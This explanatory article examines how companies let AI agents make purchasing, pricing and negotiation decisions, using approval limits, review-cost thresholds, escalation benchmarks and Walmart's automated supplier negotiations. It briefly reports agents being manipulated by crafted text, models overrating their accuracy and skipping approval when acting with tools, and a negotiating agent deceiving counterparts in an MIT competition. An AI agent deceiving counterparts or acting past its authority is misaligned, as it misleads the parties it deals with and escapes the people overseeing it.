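# Granting AI agents authority over purchasing, pricing and operational decisions inside companies

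## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority inside a company?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through other systems, such as placing an order, issuing a refund or changing a price. It has authority inside a company when the company permits it to make such decisions, not just when it is able to. Companies have long had rules about which employees may commit money, how much they may commit, and who must sign off. Companies that use agents now extend these rules to software, and much of the difficulty comes from assumptions about people built into the rules.

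### One order for spare parts

Suppose a bottling plant needs $3,800 worth of bearings and seals for a pump. A maintenance technician notices the wear and fills in a request naming the parts, the quantity and the budget to charge. A supervisor approves it. The purchasing department picks a supplier and sends a purchase order, the document that commits the company to buy. When the box arrives, someone counts the parts and signs a receiving report. A clerk in accounts payable, the office that pays the bills, then checks the supplier's invoice and releases the money.

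Along this route, people decide whether the pump needs the parts, whether the expense is proper, whether the supplier's terms are good enough and whether the right goods came. An agent could make most of these decisions. It could watch the stock level, write the request, check the budget, collect quotes, send the order and pay, but a person would still have to unpack the goods. Products already exist for much of this work. Activant Capital's *Agentic Procurement* (2026), an investor's overview of the market, covers agents from the card company Ramp that sort requests, find vendors and review contract terms, as well as software from Pactum that negotiates with suppliers.

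The check before payment is called the three-way match. The University of Texas at El Paso's *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines it as a comparison of the purchase order (what the buyer ordered and at what price), the receiving document (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier wants to be paid). Payment goes ahead only if all three agree. If the supplier bills $4,300 for the pump parts and the purchase order shows a different price, the match fails and somebody has to find out why. An invoice for parts that never arrived also fails, provided that whoever signed the receiving document checked the delivery.

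Software took over much of this step well before AI agents existed. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* explains how to set ordinary accounting software to run the match and hold discrepancies for approval, and an internal audit checklist at the University of Toledo includes the question of whether computer routines approve invoices on an exact match. Under Clemson University's *Procurement Policies and Procedures*, an invoice of $2,500 or less that agrees with its order does not need a receipt. The system notifies the buyer and pays unless the buyer objects within five days. Clemson's reason is that the risk is low compared with the effort of documenting a receipt.

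Companies already pay some bills without a person's approval, using matching routines that compare numbers under a fixed rule. An agent can also make choices, such as deciding that a cheaper bearing from another supplier will do. In *AI Agents in Action* (2026), the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Capgemini make the same distinction. They say an agent suits a task whose goal and constraints people can describe but whose steps they cannot, while a fully scripted workflow is just automation.

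### Who may approve what

The supervisor's right to approve the $3,800 comes from a delegation-of-authority policy, the company's written rules on who may commit it to what, up to which amount, and with whose approval. Authority under such a policy starts with the board, which delegates it to management. Under Service Stream's *Authority Delegations Policy* (2023), the Australian contractor's board reserves certain matters for itself and delegates everything else needed for daily management to the managing director, who sub-delegates to executives and staff. Requests go up through management, and AVZ Minerals' *Levels of Authority Policy* sets out, as a general principle, that they are escalated to the next level.

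The policy usually sets out its limits in a table. At Macalester College, an administrative assistant may approve $500, the chair of an academic department $2,000, an administrative manager $5,000 and a director $10,000, so the manager could approve the pump parts but the department chair could not. Upper Iowa University requires a budget officer's signature for purchases up to $5,000 and more signatures for larger sums, including the board of trustees' for anything over $100,000. The invented sample below applies Upper Iowa's purchase bands to a factory, and the last two rows set limits on refunds and prices in the same way.

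| Decision | Amount | Who requests | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase within budget | Up to $5,000 | Maintenance technician | Maintenance supervisor |
| Purchase within budget | $5,001 to $10,000 | Maintenance supervisor | Plant director |
| Purchase within budget | $10,001 to $50,000 | Plant director | Chief financial officer |
| Purchase within budget | $50,001 to $100,000 | Plant director | Chief financial officer and chief executive |
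| Any purchase | Over $100,000 | Chief executive | Board |
| Customer refund | Up to $250 | Service representative | Service team leader |
| Discount off list price | Up to 10% | Salesperson | Sales manager |

Real tables are more detailed. A sample policy from the Association of Corporate Counsel, a body for in-house lawyers, uses letters to mark who requests, confirms and approves, and who only needs to be told.

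Authority of this kind belongs to a position more than to a person. At Carbon Revolution, an Australian wheel maker, anyone temporarily filling a post has its authority, and nobody may delegate authority that was delegated to them. Read literally, that ban would stop a supervisor from letting an agent approve routine orders under the supervisor's own $5,000 limit, so the company would have to give the agent its own line in the table. The World Economic Forum applies a similar principle to agents that call other agents. An agent cannot delegate authority it does not hold, and the agent it calls may do only what both have permission to do.

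Limits alone would not stop a dishonest supervisor from buying $4,900 of unneeded parts from a relative every week. Companies therefore also rely on segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may request, approve, receive and pay for the same purchase. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that the US Government Accountability Office writes for federal agencies, separates authorizing a transaction from recording it, reviewing it and handling the goods. At Carbon Revolution, whoever raises a purchase order cannot approve its payment, apart from listed exceptions. GAO acknowledges that two employees who collude can still get around segregation of duties.

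Agents call for one more separation of duties. The people who can configure an AI system should not also approve or review its output, according to *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), published by COSO, a committee of five American accounting and auditing associations whose internal control framework many companies use. In the pump parts example, anyone who can raise the agent's limit from $500 to $50,000 can in effect approve every order in between.

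### Authority, capability and control

A person with keys to the stockroom generally understands that they don't have permission to empty it, but software lacks that understanding unless someone builds it in. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu define capability as what a system is able to do and authority as the legitimate right to do it. They argue that without working access controls the distinction disappears, and a system acts up to the limit of what it can do.

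Suppose the plant permits an agent to buy spare parts up to $1,000 an order and gives it the purchasing department's login to a supplier's website. The agent has authority to buy only those parts, but it has the capability to buy anything the supplier sells, including forklifts, up to the plant's credit limit there. Technical controls can narrow this gap but never close it completely, because a login or digital token captures only part of what the company meant. For example, it is hard to make a login enforce the condition that the agent may buy parts only if the pump really needs them.

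In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows little about a subordinate's proposal does best to approve it, because an alternative might be worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

In their model, the subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, where *E* is the probability that the superior learns the facts and *e* is the probability that the subordinate does. If an AI agent always has a worked-out proposal and its supervisor looks properly into one request in ten, the supervisor signs every decision but controls only a tenth of them. Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate in the model, and a fast agent can create plenty of both. *Behavioural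 feasible set* (Park, 2026), by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, extends the argument to AI systems, which can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even where managers keep the formal sign-off.

### Four degrees of delegation

How much authority a company gives an agent depends on which steps it leaves to a person. With the pump parts, the agent might only *recommend*, reporting that the bearings are wearing out and naming a supplier, while a person does the rest. It might *prepare the action*, filling in the request and drafting the purchase order for a person to send. It might *act after approval*, sending the order itself once the supervisor has clicked a button. Or it might *act alone within limits*, sending the order without asking anyone because $3,800 is under its spending limit and the supplier is on the approved list.

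Bucci and Lu argue that a system that analyses or recommends influences a decision but exercises no authority until it executes an operation that commits resources or changes something in the world. That is right about formal authority, though Aghion and Tirole's supervisor shows how much control can shift before anything is executed. Letting an agent send orders after approval, rather than only prepare them, also matters more than it looks, because the agent must then hold credentials that can send orders, and only the approval check prevents a bad draft from becoming a binding commitment.

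One system can have several degrees of authority at once. In an example from COSO, an agent that reconciles accounts posts an entry on its own if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and the entry breaks no policy. It sends everything else to a person, with the context needed to judge it. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people.

The following sections mainly cover agents that act alone within limits. They cover agents that act after approval when the value of that approval is in doubt, and mostly leave out agents that only recommend or prepare.

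### Why an agent is not a new employee with a limit

One approach is to treat the agent like a new employee, with a row in the company's approval table, a limit on its authority and a manager. Activant Capital, which has stakes in companies that sell such software, comes close to this view. It argues that approval matrices, purchasing cards and the three-way match already give companies most of the controls that consumers' shopping agents still lack, and that the main gap is who is accountable when something goes wrong.

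This is partly right. The payment machinery does carry over, and an agent never gets tired or takes a kickback. GAO also considers automated controls more reliable than manual ones because they are less open to human error. But that judgement fits software with fixed rules better than it fits a language model, whose output COSO describes as probabilistic and sometimes confidently wrong. An outsider may also be able to manipulate an agent with crafted text, which COSO lists among the new routes to fraud.

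The ceiling in the table also depends on orders being placed at a human pace. A buyer with a $5,000 per-order limit who places four orders a day can commit at most $20,000 before anyone reviews the day's work. An agent with the same limit that places forty orders an hour can commit $200,000 in an hour without exceeding the limit on any order.

A clerk who misreads a price list probably gets a few orders wrong before a colleague notices, but an agent with a wrong setting repeats the error in every transaction it handles. In one of COSO's illustrations, a single wrong currency parameter made an automated system reject many valid matches between company accounts, which delayed the month-end close by two days. The error did little harm because the system stopped for human review. In an agent that makes payments or sets prices, the same fault would send wrong payments or prices to suppliers and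 customers.

A company can also copy an agent, unlike a human buyer, and the copies share the agent's faults. The World Economic Forum warns that many of a company's agents may run on one model, so a single weakness can spread through all of them. This can weaken segregation of duties. If one agent requests the parts, another approves them and a third matches the invoice, the table shows three parties, but all three agents may miss the same forged quote if they run on the same model. Agents can therefore defeat the rule by making the same mistake, whereas people would have to collude.

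A company cannot predict when an AI agent will stop and ask about an ambiguous instruction. Bucci and Lu make a stronger claim, that human delegates can interpret such an instruction, ask about it or decline to act, and that automated systems do not replicate this. That is too strong for current models, which do interpret context, and the World Economic Forum treats this ability as what sets agents apart from older software. A company also does not fully control what shaped the agent's judgment. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which the AI provider trains a model toward values such as honesty and avoiding harm. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the business context gave it legitimate reason to, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. Park's scenarios were high-stakes management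 dilemmas, so the result may matter little for buying bearings and rather more for setting prices.

An agent can also change without anyone in the company deciding to change it, because a provider can update its model at any time. The Queensland Government's *Delegations Structure*, a template for project companies, calls for a review of delegations at least once a year, which is reasonable when the people in the posts stay much the same. For model updates, COSO wants companies to reassess the risk before the change reaches operations.

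Finally, a limit on an employee works partly because the employee can be punished for breaking it. A buyer who abuses a limit can lose a job and a reputation, and may have to pay the money back. An agent has no career to protect and no assets from which to recover a loss. The World Economic Forum compares deploying an agent to hiring an employee, but says the likeness is only structural because agents have no clear legal status, moral responsibility or reputational incentive. Any penalty has to fall on the people who configured the agent, set its limit or were supposed to monitor it, and the Forum wants companies to name those people for every agent they deploy.

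## Which decisions can an agent take without human sign-off?

Reviewing an agent's decision takes time and prevents some errors. If the errors it would prevent cost less than the review, the agent may as well act alone. For routine purchases, this comparison gives a dollar threshold below which the agent can buy without sign-off, but for several kinds of decision the threshold gives the wrong answer.

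### A threshold from four numbers

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the error, *s* the share of the transaction's value *V* that an error destroys, and *c* the cost of a review, including the delay. On average a review saves *p* × *d* × *s* × *V*, so it pays when

*p* × *d* × *s* × *V* > *c*

and the threshold is *c* / (*p* × *d* × *s*).

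Suppose a review at the bottling plant costs $25, the agent gets 2% of its orders wrong, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and a wrong order wastes half its value. The threshold is then 25 / (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5), or $5,000. The $3,800 order for pump parts can go out without approval, because reviewing it would save only $19 on average.

This is a version of the cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work by Murphy in 1977. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives nearly the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. In Lonkar's version, review is worthwhile when *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the chance that the software is right, *r* is the chance that an error remains after review, and *L* is the loss from an error. Setting *q* = 1 − *p*, *r* = *p*(1 − *d*)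 and *L* = *sV* gives the rule above.

The threshold moves a lot when the inputs change:

| Case | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Numbers above | $5,000 |
| Agent gets 0.2% of orders wrong instead of 2% | $50,000 |
| Reviewer catches 10% of errors instead of 50% | $25,000 |
| Review costs $100 instead of $25 | $20,000 |
| Supplier takes wrong orders back for a 15% fee | About $16,700 |
| Nobody will take a wrong order back | $2,500 |

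Review is worth less when reviewers catch few errors, so the threshold for requiring sign-off rises. This is a reason to improve the reviews or find another control, not to trust the agent more.

The inputs also depend on each other. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Lowering the threshold sends that reviewer more orders and so reduces *d*. (A later section covers how often reviewers catch errors in practice.) *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of the other work that waits during a review. A review that costs $25 in a quiet week might cost $100 at the end of the month.

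### One fault in a thousand orders

The formula treats each order separately. Suppose the agent places 1,000 orders a day, each for $400. Reviewing an order saves $2 on average, so nobody reviews any. Then someone changes a setting, and the agent starts ordering boxes where it should order single units. Every order is now wrong, and at *s* = 50% the company loses $200,000 a day, although no order comes near the threshold.

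An average error rate doesn't show this risk. If the 2% of errors are unrelated, about twenty orders go wrong each day and the company loses about $4,000. If they all come from a fault that occurs one day in fifty, the average daily loss is the same, but the company loses the full $200,000 in one day.

Sampling works much better here than the per-order formula implies. Checking one order on a bad day has a 50% chance of exposing the fault, and checking five has a 97% chance if the checks are independent. Five checks cost $125 a day and, if done before the orders go out, save almost $3,900 a day on average. The savings estimate is somewhat optimistic, because a reviewer who overlooks the wrong unit once will probably overlook it again.

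Errors can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a cost model in which the expected harm from an unreviewed action rises with the share of actions left unreviewed. If errors didn't spread, the company should review everything or nothing, depending on whether the harm exceeds the cost of review. Because they do, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when the harm per action is less than that cost. In the paper's example, the company should review about a fifth of actions when the harm is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when the harm is 80% of it. These figures depend on an assumed rate of spread, which a company would have to estimate for itself.

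A second agent on the same model is a weak reviewer, and using one also weakens segregation of duties. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents on the same model tended to fail together. A company therefore can't multiply their separate error rates to get the chance that both are wrong.

### Harms that the price does not measure

The pump order includes $300 worth of seals that touch the drinks. If the agent picks a rubber that isn't safe for food, the plant may have to throw away a $60,000 batch. The formula doesn't account for this because it ties the loss to the price of the order. If the chance of that mistake is 0.5%, a review that catches it half the time saves $150 on average, six times what the review costs.

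Replacing *s* × *V* with *L*, the total loss from an error, fixes this. At the plant's usual 2% error rate, a review is then worth its cost for any decision whose failure would cost more than $2,500, regardless of the purchase price.

Nobody can sensibly estimate *L* for some decisions, such as paying a firm under sanctions, promising a customer something the company can't deliver, or dropping a supplier that the plant will need next year. Companies usually handle these by category. Under the scheme in *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount always go to a person, however well the agent performs on other tasks.

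There is a statistical argument for assessing safety separately from other aspects of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and treats it as a hard constraint, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Lonkar proves more generally that, under any weighted average, a system can score higher overall while doing worse on what matters most.

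### What to check besides the amount

Whether the company can undo a decision matters as much as its price. A right to return goods lowers *s*, so the threshold in the table is about $16,700 for returnable orders and $2,500 for non-returnable ones. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, classes financial trades, deleted databases and emails to outsiders as irreversible, and drafts and flagged database entries as reversible. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contrasts a change to stored software code, which a programmer can reverse, with commands to an industrial chemical process. A purchase order falls between reversible and irreversible because the supplier may refuse a cancellation.

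A right of return is useful only if someone notices the error in time. If the agent spaces its 1,000 orders evenly around the clock, the wrong-unit fault costs about $8,300 if someone notices it within an hour and $6 million if no one notices for thirty days. Staff can see a wrong quantity when the boxes arrive, but they may not notice an excessive price until someone asks for another quote. For decisions that an agent repeats, the relevant amount is the loss per decision times the number of decisions it makes before anyone notices.

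Bad data can increase losses without changing the threshold that the formula gives. If the stock count is a week old, the agent may order parts for a shortage that has already ended, and a reviewer who reads the same count will approve the order. Suppose old data doubles *p* to 4% and halves *d* to 25%. The threshold stays at $5,000, but losses on unreviewed orders double. More review won't fix this unless the reviewer can see better evidence. Lonkar wants reviewers to see the original document beside the figure that the software extracted, so they can notice when the software has turned 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

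The arithmetic so far also treats errors as accidents. A supplier who learns that nobody reads orders under $5,000 has a reason to quote $4,900, and a customer who finds wording that produces an undeserved refund will probably use it again. In such cases *p* depends on what people can gain by deceiving the agent. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks from their measurements, so a good score on their tests is no guide to *p* here. A refund to a stranger should therefore need approval at a lower amount than a reorder from a long-standing supplier at a contract price.

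### Leaving the choice to the agent

Test results suggest that a company may not be able to rely on simply telling an agent to ask whenever a decision looks risky, because models differ widely in how much they respond to risk. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Making an action irreversible reduced how often the models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. These figures are rough, because about half of the paired scenarios behind them also differed in some other way.

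All ten models stopped and asked less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. An agent that gives sensible answers about when it would ask may therefore not ask when placing orders.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight older models on tasks such as loan approval and predicting hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition. They also had different thresholds for acting rather than escalating to a human. GPT-5-mini acted more often than it escalated once its accuracy passed about 53%, but GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%. Switching models can therefore also change when an agent acts without sign-off.

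Written rules work better. When an explicit policy settled the right answer, the three models that Pochampally tested this way scored at least 97%. The company should write down its criteria and estimate error rates from checked outcomes instead of relying on the agent's sense of risk.

### Three methods applied to the pump order

Several published methods try to turn criteria like these into a procedure. Three of them treat the $3,800 order, with its ordinary bearings and food-contact seals, quite differently from one another.

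The World Economic Forum proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, a written record of what one agent may do in one workflow. The company classes each action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. It also keeps a register of consequential events that records why each one matters, whether the company can reverse it, what checkpoint applies, who approves it and where to escalate problems. A plant might, for example, permit reorders of listed bearings, make orders for food-contact seals conditional on an engineer's approval, and prohibit purchases from new suppliers. The checkpoint could also be a coded rule, such as one that rejects any rubber missing from an approved list.

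This catches the seals only if someone has listed them. It also leaves the company to set the amounts. The Forum developed the profile through working groups, workshops and interviews, and does not report any trial of it.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) measures how independently an agent works. The score is *w*₁ × *IR* + *w*₂ × (1 − *CR*), where *IR* is the share of tasks the agent set for itself, *CR* is the share on which it consulted someone, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the pump order takes ten tasks, and the agent set nine of them itself and consulted a person on one. With equal weights, it scores 0.90. Without the consultation, it would score 0.95.

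Neither the price nor the seals affect this score, so a $380,000 order that took the same ten steps would get the same result. The method therefore can't be used to decide whether the order needs approval, but it could still be useful for showing that an agent has stopped asking for approval after a model update.

Trumpler and colleagues tested their score in 240 runs of the beer game, a standard simulation in which a factory, distributor, wholesaler and retailer order from one another with delays. Higher autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The results for the factory and wholesaler were too noisy to distinguish from no effect. The simulated person approved every request, so the experiment could not test whether asking a person improves decisions.

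*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope if the probability that the agent has understood the task, used acceptable evidence, followed the permitted procedure and stayed within its authority exceeds a required level. That level rises with the severity of the action. In the paper's example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. Otherwise, it must ask.

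They don't specify the required confidence level, but the threshold formula, 1 − *c* / (*d* × *L*), gives it. A wrong pump order wastes $1,900, so the agent needs 97.4% confidence. If each of the four conditions independently has a 99.5% chance of holding, all four hold about 98% of the time, so the agent can place the order. For the seals, a $60,000 batch is at stake, which raises the required level to 99.9%, so the agent must ask.

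The envelope can also bar a sequence of steps that are each acceptable alone, such as splitting a $7,600 purchase into two orders of $3,800. The method's weak point is the probability, because the models tested by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju judged their own accuracy badly. Armesto and Kolb describe their paper as a conceptual framework and report no empirical evaluation.

The Forum's profile is probably the most practical starting point for now, since it doesn't require a probability that companies can't yet measure well. None of the three provides tested dollar limits. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a reference model by an IBM engineer, also leaves escalation thresholds by risk and amount for future work.

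### Widening authority as a record builds up

Companies often give a new buyer a low spending limit and raise it after a year of good work. The Forum similarly recommends starting agents where errors are cheap and reversible, and expanding their authority only when the evidence supports it. Companies begin with tail spend (many small purchases from many suppliers) partly because errors there cost little and can be reversed.

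*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) sets an agent's level of autonomy separately for each skill. An agent moves up a level only when there is evidence that it is competent at that skill and a person has recorded their authorization, but the system moves it down automatically when quality drops. Under *The Agentic Company OS*, a sales agent may assess sales leads on its own but only draft contract negotiations.

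The threshold formula seems to support widening an agent's authority after a good record, because the record lowers the estimate of *p*. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent cases, the company can be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. About 150 error-free orders therefore support the 2% rate used to set the $5,000 threshold, and about 1,500 would support a 0.2% rate and a $50,000 threshold. An agent that places forty orders an hour could reach 1,500 in two days, but the company would need longer to find out whether those orders were error-free.

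Those 1,500 orders, however, were probably small ones for catalogue parts. A $50,000 order may involve a custom specification, a negotiated price and a contract with penalties, and the agent's error rate on such orders could be much higher. Lonkar warns that even a large sample can mislead if the cases resemble one another, as invoices from one supplier do. If the plant places twenty orders a year above $50,000, collecting 150 of them would take seven and a half years. The plant will have replaced the model by then, and Pan and colleagues note that evidence of reliability is no longer valid when the model, data or tools change.

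A single trust score can make this worse, because a good record can outweigh the danger that should trigger a review. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) sets an agent's authority at 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, an agent with perfect trust and stability gets 0.6 even at maximum risk, while an agent at 0.5 on both gets only 0.4 at zero risk. The weights are design choices, and the results come from simulation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) starts from the sounder principle that authority should be reversible and depend on current evidence, not simply rise as an agent matures.

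An agent's successful record on small orders is good evidence for letting it place more orders of the same kind, and perhaps somewhat larger ones. The company needs evidence from large decisions before it lets the agent make them. It can get some by having the agent draft large decisions while people make the final choice, or by testing the agent on past cases with known outcomes. But past cases can't show how a supplier might change its behavior once it learns that the agent can commit $50,000.

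## Why do companies start with small, frequent purchases?

Companies start with small, frequent purchases partly because mistakes on them cost little. Most companies also don't negotiate these purchases, known as tail spend, because a buyer's time would cost more than a better deal would save. An agent can therefore save money even if it negotiates worse than a good buyer, since the company would otherwise accept the supplier's terms.

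### What a negotiation has to save

Suppose a buyer costs $75 an hour and needs eight hours to prepare and conduct a negotiation, for a total of $600. If half of such negotiations succeed, and a success lowers the price by 3%, the average saving is 1.5% of the contract's value. The negotiation then saves more than it costs only on contracts above $40,000. If an agent can run the same negotiation for $30, the break-even value falls to $2,000.

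Companies look for purchases that are frequent as well as small because the agent also has a set-up cost. Someone has to clean the supplier data, decide what the company will concede and have lawyers check the wording. If this costs $50,000 and the company runs 100 negotiations, set-up adds $500 to the cost of each, and the break-even value rises to about $35,000, barely below the human buyer's. With 2,500 negotiations, set-up adds only $20 to each, and the break-even value is about $3,300.

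According to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), Walmart had more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Hiring enough buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost more than it gained.

### How an automated negotiation runs

Suppose the bottling plant buys $30,000 worth of pump parts a year from one supplier and pays 30 days after each invoice. The contract is too small for a human buyer to negotiate. Before the agent contacts the supplier, the company sets a target of 5% off and 45 days to pay. It also lists the concessions the agent may offer, which are faster payment or a promise of 60 days' notice before ending the contract. Finally, it sets a walk-away point, rejecting any package worth less than 1% of the contract.

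To compare packages, the agent needs to know how much a delay in payment is worth. If the plant borrows at 6% a year, each day's delay is worth about 0.016% of the bill.

| Offer | Discount | Days to pay | Approximate yearly value to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's opening | 5% | 45 | $1,570 |
| Supplier's first reply | 0% | 60 | $150 |
| Supplier's second reply | 2% | 30 | $600 |
| Agent's trade | 3% | 10 | $800 |

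The supplier's first reply is below the walk-away point of $300, so the agent can't accept it. The second is acceptable, but the agent still offers faster payment in exchange for a bigger discount. If the supplier agrees, the agent closes the deal and records the new terms. If the supplier asks for something outside the list, such as a three-year commitment, the agent passes the negotiation to a buyer. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes much the same arrangement for its product, in which customers set the rules, thresholds and escalation before launch, and their staff handle anything outside the limits.

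Both sides can gain from the last trade. If the supplier borrows at 15%, being paid 20 days sooner is worth about $250 a year to it and costs the plant only about $100. The discount only moves $900 from the supplier to the plant.

### Walmart's results

Walmart licensed Pactum's software in 2019 and, after a delay caused by Covid-19, ran a three-month pilot in Canada from January 2021. It chose goods and services that it uses but doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. It limited the pilot to suppliers it had already approved, and looked for ones where it had accurate data on payment terms and saw clear room to improve those terms.

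The chatbot asked for either discounts in return for early payment or longer payment terms without a discount. Walmart could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before ending a contract, instead of keeping its right to end it immediately without cause. It also offered some suppliers the chance of more business in exchange for lower prices.

Walmart invited about 100 suppliers and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89, whereas Walmart had estimated that 20% would be enough for a positive return. Negotiations took 11 days on average, and Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated.

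The deals also extended payment terms "to an average of 35 days". That is the total length of the new terms, and Harvard Business Review doesn't give the average before the pilot, so the size of the extension is unknown. The article illustrates possible trade-offs with terms that start at 10 days. If suppliers in the pilot had previously been paid after 10 days, the extra 25 days would be worth about 0.4% of spending at 6% interest.

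Walmart then revised the scripts and extended the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa. By late 2022 the chatbot had closed deals with 68% of the suppliers approached, with an average saving of 3%. The closing rate may have improved by more than four percentage points, because the pilot's 64% excludes suppliers who declined to take part. The pilot closed deals with about 57% of all the suppliers invited.

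All of these are company figures, and Michael DeWitt, who restarted the project at Walmart International, co-wrote the article. Walmart's buyers nominated suppliers partly because they expected them to welcome a negotiation, so the pilot can't show how a typical small supplier would respond. The software was also quite limited by current standards. It led suppliers through structured scripts, and some complained that they couldn't go back to an earlier step.

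In the pilot, 83% of interviewed suppliers who had reached a deal called the system easy to use. PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*, citing a company release, reports this as 83% of suppliers, omitting that they had reached a deal.

### Other companies, and the position in 2026

Walmart has since moved closer to its core business. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes the company using AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart still uses Pactum at scale for payment terms and discounts.

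PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) names the shipping company Maersk and the telecom operator Vodafone, along with Walmart, as companies that run AI negotiators at scale. The three companies give the software different amounts of authority. Revilla and Saenz found that a human expert approves the final agreement at Maersk. They class Vodafone's system, which negotiates maintenance and operations contracts, as semi-autonomous, meaning it can accept approved clauses or adjust prices within limits while people keep the critical decisions. They describe only Walmart's system as acting alone within limits.

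Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* says that the industrial company Honeywell has run more than 2,500 autonomous negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10%. If Honeywell previously paid after 60 days, it would now pay six days later, which is worth only about 0.1% of the spending at 6% interest. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* says that Honeywell manages over $500 million of spending through the software and once saved $65,000 in a negotiation with no buyer involved. If agents negotiated all of that spending, the average negotiation covered about $200,000, so what counts as a small purchase depends a lot on the size of the company.

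Pactum also claims average savings of 11% where suppliers compete for an order and 5.2% where there is only one. The two groups probably differ in other ways, but the gap suggests some of the benefit comes from asking several suppliers for a price, which a company could do with a form email.

### What the comparisons show

None of these corporate accounts includes a control group. That matters less than it would for most business software, because companies would otherwise barely negotiate tail spend, and a signed contract with a lower price is a real change. But some suppliers might have agreed to the same terms if asked in a plain letter, and market prices might have fallen anyway. Suppliers could also recover a discount by raising their next quote. To measure the agent's effect, a company could randomly assign its small suppliers to an agent, a letter or no contact, and compare what it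 pays them over the following year.

The only field experiment with proper comparison groups found a less favourable result. In *AI and Procurement*, Cui, Li and Zhang worked with a trading company that asked suppliers for wholesale prices through female buyers, male buyers and a chatbot. Emory Business' *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence* identifies the platform as Alibaba's 1688, the largest business-to-business marketplace in China. Suppliers quoted the chatbot higher prices than they quoted people. When the buyer signalled that a smart algorithm would recommend which supplier to choose, quotes to the chatbot fell.

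The chatbot in that experiment asked for prices but didn't bargain as current agents do, so the size of the penalty may well have changed. The finding still matters for the choice of baseline, because a company that replaces a human inquiry with an automated one can get a worse opening price, and the agent must make up that difference before it saves anything.

*Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) compared a competitive chatbot buyer with a collaborative one. In three experiments, two with business students and one with professional negotiators, people played the supplier against a chatbot based on ChatGPT. The competitive chatbot won larger discounts, better payment terms and quicker deals, but suppliers trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. The experiments had no human buyer for comparison, so they help a company choose how its agent should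 behave but not whether to use one.

### When the supplier also has an agent

In February 2025, researchers led by Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan at MIT held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents. The agents bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*). They all ran on the same model, so the differences between them came from their instructions.

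Agents with warm instructions reached more deals and did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents claimed more when they reached a deal, but they created less joint value and were more likely to deadlock. The overall winner prepared at length before making any offer, working out its priorities, its price limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed.

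The agent that claimed the most value used a different method, deceiving its counterparts into revealing their bargaining positions. The other agents rated it among the worst to deal with, but they had already revealed their positions by then. A company can reduce this risk by withholding its walk-away price from its own agent and having a separate program check each proposed deal against that price. The agent then can't reveal the price, although it will bargain somewhat less precisely without it.

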